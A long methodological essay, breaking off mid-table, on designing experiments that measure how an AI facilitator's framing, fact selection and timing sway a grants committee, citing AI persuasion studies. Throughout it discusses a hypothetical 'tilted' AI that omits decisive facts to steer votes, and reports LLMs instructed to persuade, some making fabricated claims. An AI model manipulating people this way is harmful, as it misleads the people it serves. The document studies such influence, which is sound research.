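Two texts can pass all these checks and still differ in a way nobody thought of. Fong and Grimmer call a feature such as framing a *latent treatment*, because researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may change other features too. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) similarly points out that researchers can usually randomize only whole texts, although they want to know the effect of a feature within them. Randomly assigning committees to texts makes the two groups of committees comparable, but it doesn't remove other differences between the texts.

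Suppose favorable wording adds 4 points to A's share of the decisions, and a confident word such as "clearly" adds 6. If 80 percent of the tilted texts contain such a word and only 30 percent of the neutral ones do, the measured effect of framing is

4 + 6 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 7 points

Three of the seven points come from confidence, and a larger number of committees would only make the wrong answer more precise.

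Fong and Grimmer found that such problems are common. In one of their examples, an experiment tested whether appeals to ethnic identity raise voter turnout. The comparison text encouraged recycling, so only the text with the ethnic appeal encouraged voting. They also reviewed 51 articles with text treatments from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66 percent were open to this problem, and 97 percent used a single text for each condition.

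If each condition uses only one text, the quirks of that text affect the result. Suppose the effect on A's share varies between texts with the same facts and slant, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Comparing one tilted text with one neutral text then gives an error of about 6 × √2 = 8.5 points, however many committees take part. With 50 texts of each kind, the error falls to 8.5/√50 = 1.2 points, which is small compared with the 3.8 points of chance error that remain with 710 committees. Xu and colleagues used eight summaries, one for each topic and stance, so their average depends on a single text only slightly less than most do.

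Using many versions also lets researchers investigate an objection after the experiment ends. Fong and Grimmer tested whether reading about an earlier US commitment to Hong Kong made Americans more willing to support protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the statement about the commitment and varied the other arguments that appeared with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the statement raised support by 5.2 points in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

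These texts also mentioned dates around 1990 more often, which might have reminded readers of a time when the United States was more dominant. Fong and Grimmer could adjust for the dates because some versions had them and others did not. The estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment.

Adding more versions doesn't remove a flaw that all of them share. If one model writes all 50 tilted texts from one prompt and tends to sound confident whenever it is favorable, the 3-point error in the example above remains. The versions should come from several models or writers working independently, though even then they may share some habits.

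Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an LLM told to change one concept in a text can also change related ones, because it has learned which words go together in real texts. They propose a statistical correction that uses the model's internal representation of each text, the numbers from which it produces the words. A neural network learns to predict readers' responses from these numbers and condenses them into a summary of the other features that affect those responses. The analysis then adjusts for this summary when comparing texts with and without the concept. The method requires an open model, because companies with closed models do not reveal the representation.

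For 5,291 ratings of politicians' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100, the method gave an estimated increase of 4.9 points for a military background (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods gave −4.3 and 45.7 points for the same data, and the second figure is hardly believable on such a scale.

The correction depends on an assumption that Imai and Nakamura call *separability*, which is that the feature of interest can change without changing the other features that affect readers. If every favorable text is confident and no neutral text is, no adjustment can separate the effect of favorability from the effect of confidence. All the methods, including their own, performed poorly in simulations that probably violated the assumption. One warning sign is that the other features almost perfectly predict whether a text has the feature of interest. Equivalence framing has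 a fair chance of meeting the assumption. Emphasis framing usually does not, because it is hard to present a program as a matter of cost without mentioning what it costs. The smallest sample in their simulations was 1,000, so it is unclear how well the method would work with 710 committees.

### What the choice of words tells a reader

Even a perfectly matched pair of texts may not give readers the same information, because people draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of words. Shoppers rate ground beef more favorably when the label reads "75% lean" than "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative in which shoppers infer from "75% lean" that ground beef is typically less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that it is typically less fatty. Fisher discusses this in *Meaning and framing* as information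 about a reference point.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, propose a stricter standard than logical equivalence, which they call *information equivalence*. Two wordings meet it only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant to the decision. If two wordings fail this standard, responding to them differently is not necessarily irrational. A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) goes further and treats framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

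In the committee's case, "80 of 100 pupils finished" may suggest that fewer pupils usually finish such programs, while "20 of 100 dropped out" may suggest that fewer usually drop out. The list of propositions includes neither comparison, so the coders could easily approve both texts.

The size of the framing effect depends on which facts the experimenter holds fixed. If these are only the facts that the text states, then anything members infer from the wording counts as part of the effect. If they also include everything that members infer, the effect is smaller and might disappear. The first definition is more practical because an experimenter can control what a text states but not what five people read into it. Under that definition, however, a framing effect does not prove that the members were irrational, since they may have drawn reasonable inferences from the wording.

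The inference is also less reliable when the AI is tilted. A speaker's choice of words is evidence about the usual completion rate only if the speaker would have chosen different words at a different rate. The tilted AI would report the 80 pupils who finished whether comparable programs kept 60 percent or 95 percent. Members who interpret its wording as they would a frank colleague's may therefore draw a false conclusion from true statements.

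An experimenter can test how much of the effect comes from such inferences by adding the missing comparison to both versions, for instance that about 80 percent of pupils finish comparable programs. If the effect of framing then falls from 4 points to 1, the inference probably accounted for most of it. The extra sentence might also weaken framing just by giving members more information. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), wording made a 19-point difference among students who read little and no clear difference among those who read more, though the students chose how much to read. The experimenter can also tell members that a coin toss decided the wording, so that they have no reason to infer anything from it.

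The answer would help the foundation choose a remedy. If members are guessing at the usual completion rate, the AI should state it. If they are swayed because "finished" sounds more pleasant, the standard form with both numbers is more likely to help.

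## Changing which facts the group sees

In the factorial design, the AI's tilted choice of facts left out the tutoring program's budget overrun. That omission left the message with one fact fewer, made the remaining facts favor A more strongly, and may have kept the committee from seeing the fact that would have decided the vote. An experimenter can vary the number of facts, their balance and the presence of a decisive fact separately. The distinction matters when the foundation chooses a remedy, because an AI required to mention as many points for B as for A can add trivial points for B and still leave out the decisive one.

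### Drawing facts from a fixed pool

The experimenter first lists true facts about the two applications, for example six that favor A and six that favor B. A weakness of B, the clinic, counts as a fact for A. Other people rate in advance which option each fact favors, since the experimenter may misjudge this.

Each fact has one fixed sentence and a fixed place in the message. The sentences avoid words like "however" and "also", which depend on what comes before. When the message omits a fact, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it, such as one about the color of the clinic's van, so the message stays the same length and the later facts keep their places. The AI posts the message at the same point in every discussion.

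For each committee, a computer flips a coin for each of the twelve facts to decide whether to include it, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 different messages. The effect of a fact is the share of committees choosing A among those that saw it, minus the share among those that did not. Each of the other eleven facts appears about equally often in both groups, so on average they don't affect the comparison.

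This is a main effect, so testing it takes as many committees as in the factorial design: 710 if the fact has an effect of 10.5 points, and 4,900 if the effect is 4 points. Testing twelve facts at the 5 percent level also gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm if none of them has any effect.

The effect of balance is easier to estimate. Let the balance be the number of facts for A minus the number for B. Twelve coin flips give it a standard deviation of √(12 × ¼) = √3, or about 1.7 facts, and a yes/no decision near 50 percent has a standard deviation of 0.5. A regression of the decision on the balance then has a standard error of

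0.5 / (√3 × √710) = 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points per fact. The same 710 committees could therefore detect an average effect of about 3 points per fact. This estimate is more precise because it averages over all twelve facts, but for the same reason it doesn't show which of them matter.

Number and balance are easy to confuse, because adding a fact for A raises both by one. The experimenter has to replace a fact for B with a fact for A to change only the balance, and add one of each to change only the number. Adding one of each can still favor one side. If a typical fact for A adds 4 points and a typical fact for B takes away 2, each pair gains A 2 points, so a longer message would help A even if it were balanced.

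A decisive fact needs its own test. Suppose the city has already agreed to pay for the tutoring program next year, so the program hardly needs the grant. The experimenter could give every committee four facts for A and four for B, and flip a coin for each committee to decide whether the city's promise is one of the four for B. If the promise lowers A's share by 40 points more than the ordinary fact it replaces, about 50 committees would be enough to detect the difference.

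### Counting what the AI left out

These experiments control what the AI mentions but not what the members know. The members have both applications, so one of them may have read about the overrun even if the AI never brings it up. To measure the effect of an omission, the experimenter also has to control what each member knows.

Psychologists control which facts each group member sees with a *hidden-profile task*, in which each member holds facts the others lack and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Suppose five people are choosing between A and B. All five know the same three facts favoring A, and each also knows a different fact favoring B. Each member therefore sees three reasons for A and one for B, so all five start out favoring A. If they pool their facts, they have five reasons for B and only three for A.

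*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) used a larger version, in which groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers wrote ten facts about each city and surveyed people to check whether they saw each fact as positive, negative or neutral. If these count as +1, −1 and 0, the best city's total was 6 and the others' were 2 and 0. But the researchers distributed the facts so that the city with a total of 2 looked best to every member.

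The task suits measuring the selection channel because the experimenter knows the full set of facts. If the AI mentions all three facts for A and one of the five for B, it has omitted none of the facts for A and 80 percent of those for B. With real grant applications, people may disagree about which facts are relevant, so there is no definite total to count omissions against.

In the small example, the effect of a fact depends on how many others the AI has revealed. Suppose that every fact counts equally and that members consider only what they knew at the start and what the AI posts. If the AI reveals one of B's five facts, every member still knows more in favor of A. If it reveals three, two members prefer B and the other three are undecided. If it reveals four, all five members prefer B. An average effect per fact would hide the difference between the first fact, which changes nobody's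 preference, and the fourth, which gives B a majority.

Equal weights are a strong assumption, because a member who cares most about children's teeth could reasonably choose the clinic based on a single fact. In their hiring task, Córdova and colleagues told members that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. This makes the right answer clear, but a real grants committee has no such rule. Experimenters who need more material can find 65 hidden-profile tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). The tasks are for groups of AI agents, but five come from experiments with people.

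A fact can also come up in discussion without affecting the decision. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) distinguish between how a group discusses information and how it processes it, and describe both by their intensity and bias. Intensity corresponds roughly to the number of facts, and bias to their balance. The distinction is useful here because, in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator increased information sharing but had no significant effect on the final decision.

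### Instructing an AI to use more facts

The largest experiments on facts in AI persuasion changed the AI's instructions and let it choose the facts itself. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers randomized which of 19 LLMs people talked to, what additional training it had, whether it received information about the participant, and which of eight persuasion strategies it was told to use. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

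Post-training, the additional training after a model's basic training, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and the choice of strategy raised it by up to 27 percent. The AI moved opinions by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when given the "information prompt", an instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence. Some strategies that psychologists have favored, including moral reframing (tying the issue to the listener's values), did worse than the basic instruction.

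The researchers randomized the instruction, so the instruction caused the gain of 2.26 points. Hackenburg and colleagues go further and attribute much of the AI's persuasive power to *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, and each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

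The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, because nobody randomized the number of claims. The instructions that produced more claims may also have made the AI sound more expert or answer objections more directly. An AI told to persuade presumably also makes most of its claims for its own side, so the number of claims and their one-sidedness increase together. The experiments therefore can't show whether people respond to the amount of information or to its one-sidedness.

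Information density seems to be only part of the explanation. In one of the study's experiments, two open models generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. Unless claims had a much larger effect in these conversations, most of the gain came from something else, such as better-chosen facts or better wording.

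The information prompt also made the AI less accurate. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. That is roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. The prompt therefore changed more than the selection channel, which covers only true facts.

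But the false claims do not seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

A later study used the same information prompt with newer models and found no overall benefit. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. Chatbots argued about a higher US minimum wage or about in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The table shows how far they raised the share of people on the AI's side, in percentage points compared with a placebo:

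| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

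Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less so. The evidence for GPT's drop is much stronger than the evidence for the gains, which are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop does not apply to all of OpenAI's models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were at their most persuasive with the information prompt.

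To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations from their second experiment for ten persuasion strategies. The information prompt led the models to cite more sources and numbers, but this was not clearly associated with changes in attitude. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the basic prompt. The instruction to use facts may therefore have displaced a more effective strategy. These, too, are only associations. If a chatbot gives more evidence to people who keep objecting, evidence will look less effective than it is.

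So an instruction to use more facts changes much more than the facts, and the other changes may vary by model. A cleaner experiment would give the AI facts drawn at random from the pool and let it converse freely using only those. Coders would have to check that it used them and added no others. Letting the AI converse is worth the extra checking because Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message.

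### Instructing an AI to avoid facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues took the opposite approach and instructed some AIs not to use facts. Before elections in Canada and Poland, people talked to an AI that favored one of two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had talked to opposing AIs ended up 10.0 points apart in Canada and 9.9 in Poland when the AIs had their normal instructions, and 4.2 and 2.2 points apart when the AIs were told not to use facts.

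The no-facts instructions removed 59 percent of the effect in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. These figures measure the combined loss of facts, arguments and possibly some competence, so they don't show how much of the persuasion came from facts alone. The instructions also banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", and other persuasion based on reasons, and they left out a line in the normal instructions about answering concerns and counterarguments. As a result, the AI asked fewer thought-provoking questions and answered fewer objections in advance. Chen and colleagues add that forbidding a model to use facts may make it perform worse in general.

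The AI still made some factual claims in the no-facts condition. One sample message praises the Canadian candidate Mark Carney's "proven track record".

These experiments are still better evidence than a count of the strategies an AI uses. An earlier version of the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, covered only US votes. In its published peer reviews, a referee objected that strategy counts are correlational and asked for randomized strategies. The Canadian and Polish experiments randomized them, although each strategy combined several changes.

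### When members know what the AI left out

The participants in all these persuasion experiments talked to an AI alone, so nobody else could mention a fact it omitted. In a committee, one informed member can bring the fact up. Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of knowing about the tutoring program's overrun and taking it into account without the AI's help. Someone deciding alone would miss it 80 percent of the time. If five members each independently have the same chance of raising it, the probability that nobody does is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If an omission shifts the decision by 10 points when the fact stays hidden, it would shift individuals by 8 points on average and committees by about 3.

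Real groups are often worse at sharing facts than this calculation assumes. In the groups without an AI that Córdova and colleagues studied, six facts about the best candidate were each known to only one member, and members mentioned only 1.7 of them on average. According to *Quality of group decisions by board members*, groups also tend to stick with the option that most members preferred before the discussion. A fact that only one member knows may well go unmentioned, especially if it counts against the early favorite.

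Discussion could strengthen the effect of the AI's choice of facts. Alsobay and colleagues describe two well-known tendencies in groups. Members bring up shared information more often than private information, and they tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer. Anything the AI posts in the chat becomes shared information. If it leads members to favor A, they may volunteer their own facts for A and keep quiet about those for B. The committee could then move further toward A than the same five people would have alone.

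To find out which tendency is stronger, an experimenter can randomize both what the members know and what the AI mentions. The AI would either mention or omit the city's promise to fund the tutoring program, and the promise would appear in the papers of no member, one member or all five. Suppose omitting it shifts the decision by 40 points when no member knows about it, by 35 when one does and by 8 when all do. The foundation could then not rely on one careful reader and would need everyone to read the full applications. Detecting the drop from 40 points to 8 would take about 300 committees, far fewer than the same test would need with an ordinary fact.

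## Changing when the information arrives

The factorial design compared an AI message sent in the first minute with one sent after all five members had written down a first preference. The second message comes later and also reaches people who have already formed a view. If the early message changes more votes, the experiment can't show which of these two differences is responsible.

### Three meanings of "early"

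An experimenter can measure timing by the clock, relative to members' first judgments, or relative to when the group narrows its options. The clock matters if members get tired or run short of time. First judgments matter because people may defend a view once they have stated it. Narrowing matters because a fact may arrive too late to save an application the committee has already dropped.

Suppose the foundation has eight applications, including A and B, and the committee must cut them to two before the final vote. The meeting lasts 40 minutes, and the AI posts its paragraph on the tutoring program at minute 15, which is in the first half and so early by the clock. Whether it is early in the other two senses depends on the committee:

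| Committee | First preferences | List cut to two | Relative to first preferences | Relative to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minute 20 | minute 30 | early | early |
| 2 | minute 5 | minute 25 | late | early |
| 3 | minute 5 | minute 10 | late | late |

If the AI had posted at minute 3, its message would have come before both the first preferences and the cut in every committee. Delaying it by twelve minutes changes only the clock time in committee 1. In committee 2, the delay also puts the message after the first preferences, and in committee 3 it puts the message after both the first preferences and the cut.

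*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that timing should be measured relative to the cut, which it calls the screen. The paper uses this idea to reconcile two earlier findings. In one experiment, AI helped designers come up with ideas but slowed experts down when they carried them out, which suggests using it early. In another, writers who consulted a language model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterward did not, which suggests using it late. But the writers had not yet selected anything at either point, so their experiment was about timing relative to first judgments, not the screen.

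### Moving the same 15 minutes

To test this, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to five schedules of access to the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into one or more creative and feasible products. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. Four experts then rated every proposal without knowing the team's schedule.

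| AI access | Rated creativity | Ideas at the end of the search | Proposals submitted | Submitted text from before the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.10 | 22% |
| Search only | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.87 | 71% |
| Selection only | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.63 | 5% |
| Whole session | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.50 | 32% |
| Search only, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.24 | 51% |

Moving the 15 minutes of access from search to selection lowered rated creativity by 0.36 points, or 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018). Teams made an average of 14.9 queries with early access and 13.8 with late access, so the amount of use can hardly explain the drop. Late access was not detectably better than no AI.

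The evidence for the difference is good but not overwhelming. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.65 points. The result remains statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers registered in advance (p = 0.048), but not after the two strictest corrections they tried (p = 0.086 and p = 0.107). The four raters agreed with one another only modestly, although each scored the early-access teams higher on average.

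Teams with early AI access reached the screen with about five times as many written ideas as teams without AI, then discarded most of them. Teams with late access reached it with as few ideas as teams without AI and largely abandoned those ideas afterward, with only 5 percent of their submitted text matching anything from before the screen.

The timing effect also depends on how a team's result is measured and who judges it. The 0.36-point gap is in the average score of a team's proposals. A foundation that funds a single program would care more about the best proposal, where the gap was 0.22 points (p = 0.055). Late-access teams had slightly higher total scores because they submitted more proposals. A panel of ten language models rated teams with AI above teams without it, but its ratings showed no difference between early and late access.

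### The three-part formula

Huang and colleagues also give a model of why late ideas are worth less. A team has n ideas of its own, and with early access it gets a more from the AI. At the screen it keeps the best k. With late access, it keeps the best k of its own n ideas and later adds r ideas from the AI without comparing them with the rest. The expected difference in average quality between early and late access is

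[Mₖ(n + a) − Mₖ(n)] + [r/(k + r)] × [Mₖ(n) − μ] + [h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))]

Here Mₖ(N) is the expected average quality of the best k out of N ideas, and μ is the average quality of all ideas. B is the effort the team can put into developing its proposals, β is the extra effort that late AI help is worth, and h is the quality a proposal gains from its share of that effort.

The first bracket is the *screening premium*, the gain from choosing among more ideas. In a rough calibration, Huang and colleagues assume that a team keeps two ideas and that idea quality has a standard deviation of 0.47 points. The best two of 4 ideas then average 0.31 points above the mean, and the best two of 20 average 0.77 points above it, so the premium is 0.46 points.

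The middle part is the *dilution of quality*. Late ideas are unscreened, so their average quality is only μ. If a team adds two of them to the two it has kept, half of its proposals are unscreened, and average quality falls by ½ × 0.31, or about 0.16 points.

The last bracket is the *dilution of development*, the loss from spreading over four proposals the effort that would otherwise go into two. With the values from a numerical example in the paper (B = 1 and h(e) = 0.8√e), this loss is 0.8 × (√0.5 − √0.25), or about 0.17 points, if the AI doesn't help with development. If the AI's help doubles the available effort, the loss is zero.

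With these numbers the model predicts a gap of 0.62 to 0.78 points, about twice the 0.36 that Huang and colleagues measured. The screening premium alone would more than explain the measured gap. Other results also give little support to the two dilution terms. The experts rated proposals from before the screen no higher than later ones, and did not rate late-access teams below teams without AI. The late-access teams also mostly replaced their ideas, whereas the formula assumes they add to them.

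So the larger pool is the most likely reason early access helped. But the calibration assumes that teams always pick the best two ideas and that the AI's ideas are as good as their own. Also, the researchers randomized the schedule, not the size of the pool.

### Why moving access also changed the content

Huang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of timing, because moving access to the AI to a different stage also changed the content it provided. Part of this change was built into the experiment, since the AI had instructions to provide as many ideas as possible during the search stage and to refine and evaluate them during selection.

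The timing of access also changed what teams asked the AI. During the selection stage, teams that had just received access spent 29 percent of their queries asking for new options, compared with 11 percent for teams that had had access from the start. Both groups used the same model with the same instructions in the same 15 minutes. Because earlier access was assigned at random, the schedule caused the difference. Part of the difference may come from new users getting to know the tool, for example by pasting in the task description. When the researchers left out each team's first three queries of the stage, the shares fell to 21 and 9 percent, so most of the gap remained.

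A possible explanation from the model is that a team with strong ideas gains little from another and does better to develop those it has, while a team with weak ideas has reason to keep looking. Earlier access therefore changed what the AI wrote later. The fall of 0.62 standard deviations is the total effect of changing the timing of access, and an unknown part of it comes from the difference in content.

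The same would happen in the grants committee if the AI answered questions. If it posted early about the tutoring program, members might ask about the program's costs, and the AI's next message would then contain cost figures that another committee never sees. To isolate the timing channel, the experimenter therefore has to use prewritten messages, as in the factorial design. But if the aim is to find out what happens when a foundation switches on a responsive AI earlier, the experimenter should let the content change.

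Even with fixed messages, the foundation would still need to separate the effect of when a message arrives by the clock from the effect of whether it arrives before or after the screen, when a committee cuts its list. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, every team screened its ideas at minute 15, so ideas that arrived after the screen also arrived later by the clock. They propose varying the two independently. The foundation could have half of its committees cut the list at minute 10 and the other half at minute 25, with all of them giving first preferences at minute 3. A message at minute 17 would then come after the cut for the first half and before it for the second.

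### When the AI picks its own moment

These designs assume that the experimenter decides when the AI speaks. Alsobay and colleagues tested a facilitator that came close to this, with six scheduled turns per group. They report that it skipped a turn only if the group had not started talking, the AI had sent the last message, or there was a technical failure, which happened in 26 of 420 turns.

Other facilitators speak in response to the discussion. The one built by Córdova and colleagues, for example, was more likely to play devil's advocate when members agreed quickly. With such facilitators, the state of the discussion is a confounder, because it influences both whether the AI speaks and what the group decides.

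The resulting error can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that the AI may post a reminder of the clinic's strengths in each of 1,000 committees. Half have quickly agreed on A, and half are still arguing. The reminder lowers the chance that a committee funds A by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 70 to 60 percent in those that agreed quickly and from 40 to 30 percent in those still arguing. The AI posts it in 80 percent of the committees that agreed quickly and 20 percent of the others.

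Of the 500 committees with a reminder, 400 had agreed quickly, and 54 percent of the 500 fund A. Of the 500 without one, only 100 had agreed quickly, and 46 percent of the 500 fund A. The reminder lowers A's share by 10 points, but comparing the two groups makes it appear to raise A's share by 8.

In this example, an analyst would get the right answer by comparing committees with and without a reminder, separately for those that agreed quickly and those that argued. In a real chat, the analyst would have to record everything about the discussion that affected both the AI's choice and the vote. And if the AI always posts after quick agreement, there are no committees that agreed quickly without a reminder to compare with.

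### Tossing a coin at each moment

The experimenter can solve this by letting the AI choose when to send a message, then flipping a coin to determine whether the system posts it or stores it unseen. In the example, the AI tried to post in 500 committees, and the coin flips would split them into two similar groups. About 54 percent would fund A with the reminder and 64 percent without it, which gives the true difference of 10 points.

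Health researchers call a design that does this repeatedly a *micro-randomized trial*. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise sent nothing. When the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving, the person was not eligible, so the app sent nothing and did not randomize.

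For the committee, a moment is eligible when the AI has a message it would post. The trial therefore measures the effect of messages at moments the AI selects, and the result may not apply to an AI that selects different moments.

With several eligible moments per meeting, the effect of one message needs a careful definition, because it can change what happens at the later ones. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines the effect of a message at moment t on the final outcome Y as the average of

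Y(send at t if eligible) − Y(do not send at t)

At all other moments, the coin tosses continue as planned. "Excursion" refers to this brief departure from the trial's normal rules. A committee that is not eligible at moment t gets no message either way, so it contributes a difference of zero. If 40 percent of committees are eligible and the message lowers their chance of funding A by 10 percentage points, the average chance across all committees falls by 4 points.

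The effect also includes everything the message sets off. Suppose an early reminder lowers A's share by 6 points directly. It also gets members arguing, which reduces the chance that the AI will try to post again from 90 to 40 percent. A second reminder would lower A's share by another 8 points, but a coin flip would block half of these attempts. The first reminder therefore prevents a second one in 25 percent of committees, which raises A's average share by 2 points and makes the total effect a drop of 4 points.

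If the coin let every second reminder through, the total effect would be a drop of only 2 points. The result of such a trial therefore depends on how often the AI is allowed to speak, so researchers should report that probability along with the effect. Qian's method also assumes no interference, so one coin flip has to decide for the whole committee.

Qian applied the method to the 37 people in HeartSteps, using their average daily steps in the sixth week as the final outcome. The estimated effect of the first suggestion was 344 steps a day, and it shrank by 3.4 steps with each later opportunity. Qian takes this decline as a sign that early suggestions do more to form a habit. But the 95 percent intervals for both estimates include zero (−74 to 761 for the first suggestion, −7.5 to 0.7 for the trend), so the evidence that timing mattered is weak.

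A trial with committees would have similar trouble. With 200 committees and ten eligible moments in each, the average effect of one message on the vote has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the trial could detect an effect of about 6 points. The difference between the effects of messages in the first and second halves of the meeting has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it would have to be about 12.5 points for the trial to detect it as reliably.

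Researchers can get more precise results by measuring an outcome right after each moment, such as whether anyone mentions the clinic in the next two minutes. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines the effect for such yes/no outcomes. But a short-term effect may not carry over to the decision. Qian and colleagues point out that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less at other times. Similarly, a committee that discusses the clinic now may not discuss it later.

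Comparing a sent message with a withheld one does not isolate the effect of timing either, because withholding a message also changes which facts the committee receives. To isolate timing, the coin flip should determine whether the same draft is posted now or ten minutes later. The draft must not refer to the current state of the chat, since a sentence like "nobody has mentioned the clinic yet" may be false by the time it appears.

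### Changing only the order

Researchers can also vary timing without withholding anything by changing the order of topics. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) did this before AI facilitators existed, in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*. They studied a Deliberative Poll, an event where a random sample of citizens discusses policy in small groups and questions experts. Participants usually change their views between the first interview and the end of the weekend. The discussions could cause this change, but so could the briefing materials or conversations with family beforehand.

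The poll took place near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of their property-tax revenue from new businesses. Of 16 small groups, 8 discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other 8 did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues. The 132 participants included in the analysis answered the same questions by phone beforehand, again after the first session and again at the end.

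The middle measurement isolates the effect of the discussions. By then everyone had received the invitation and the briefing materials and had spent a morning deliberating, but only half had discussed revenue sharing. On a scale from −1 to 1, that half had moved 0.313 points from local control toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, while the other half had moved 0.012 points the other way (p < 0.001 for the difference). When the other half discussed the issue in the afternoon and again on Sunday, they moved 0.318 points toward sharing.

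On the airport, the groups that had discussed it moved 0.168 points and the others moved 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds, because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. This is plausible, but two issues are too few to test it.

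The experiment provides less evidence about timing itself. The order of discussion affected when people changed their positions on revenue sharing versus local control, but had no clear effect on where they ended up. The final average was 0.250 for the half that discussed the issue first and 0.232 for the half that discussed it second. A small lasting effect is still possible, because there were only 16 groups, and the eight with the same order also attended the same Saturday sessions with the experts, so one persuasive expert could have shifted all eight.

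The foundation could use the same design if its committees decided on two grants in one meeting, one for education and one for health. Half the committees would get the AI's advice on the education grant first, and the other half would get its advice on the health grant first. Every committee would take a trial vote on both grants before getting the rest of the advice. The trial vote would show the effect of the advice on each grant, apart from the effect of having an AI in the chat, and the final vote would show whether the order had a lasting effect. The trial vote should be secret, since members who have publicly backed an option may be less willing to change their minds when the rest of the advice arrives.

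## Estimating a channel that was measured but not randomized

In most experiments on AI facilitators, like the one by Córdova and colleagues, researchers randomize the AI as a whole and then code the transcripts to see what it changed. *Causal mediation analysis* uses such data to estimate how much of the AI's effect passed through a mediator that was not randomized. A mediator is something the AI changed that in turn changed the decision.

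Suppose the county hospital plans to start its own mobile dental clinic next year, so the clinic in option B is hardly needed. The foundation randomly assigns 200 committees, 100 to each version of the AI. Coders who don't know which version a committee had then mark whether anyone, the AI or a member, raised the hospital's plan before the vote. The (invented) results are:

| AI | Fact raised? | Committees | Chose A | Share choosing A |
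|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | no | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| neutral | yes | 30 | 15 | 50% |
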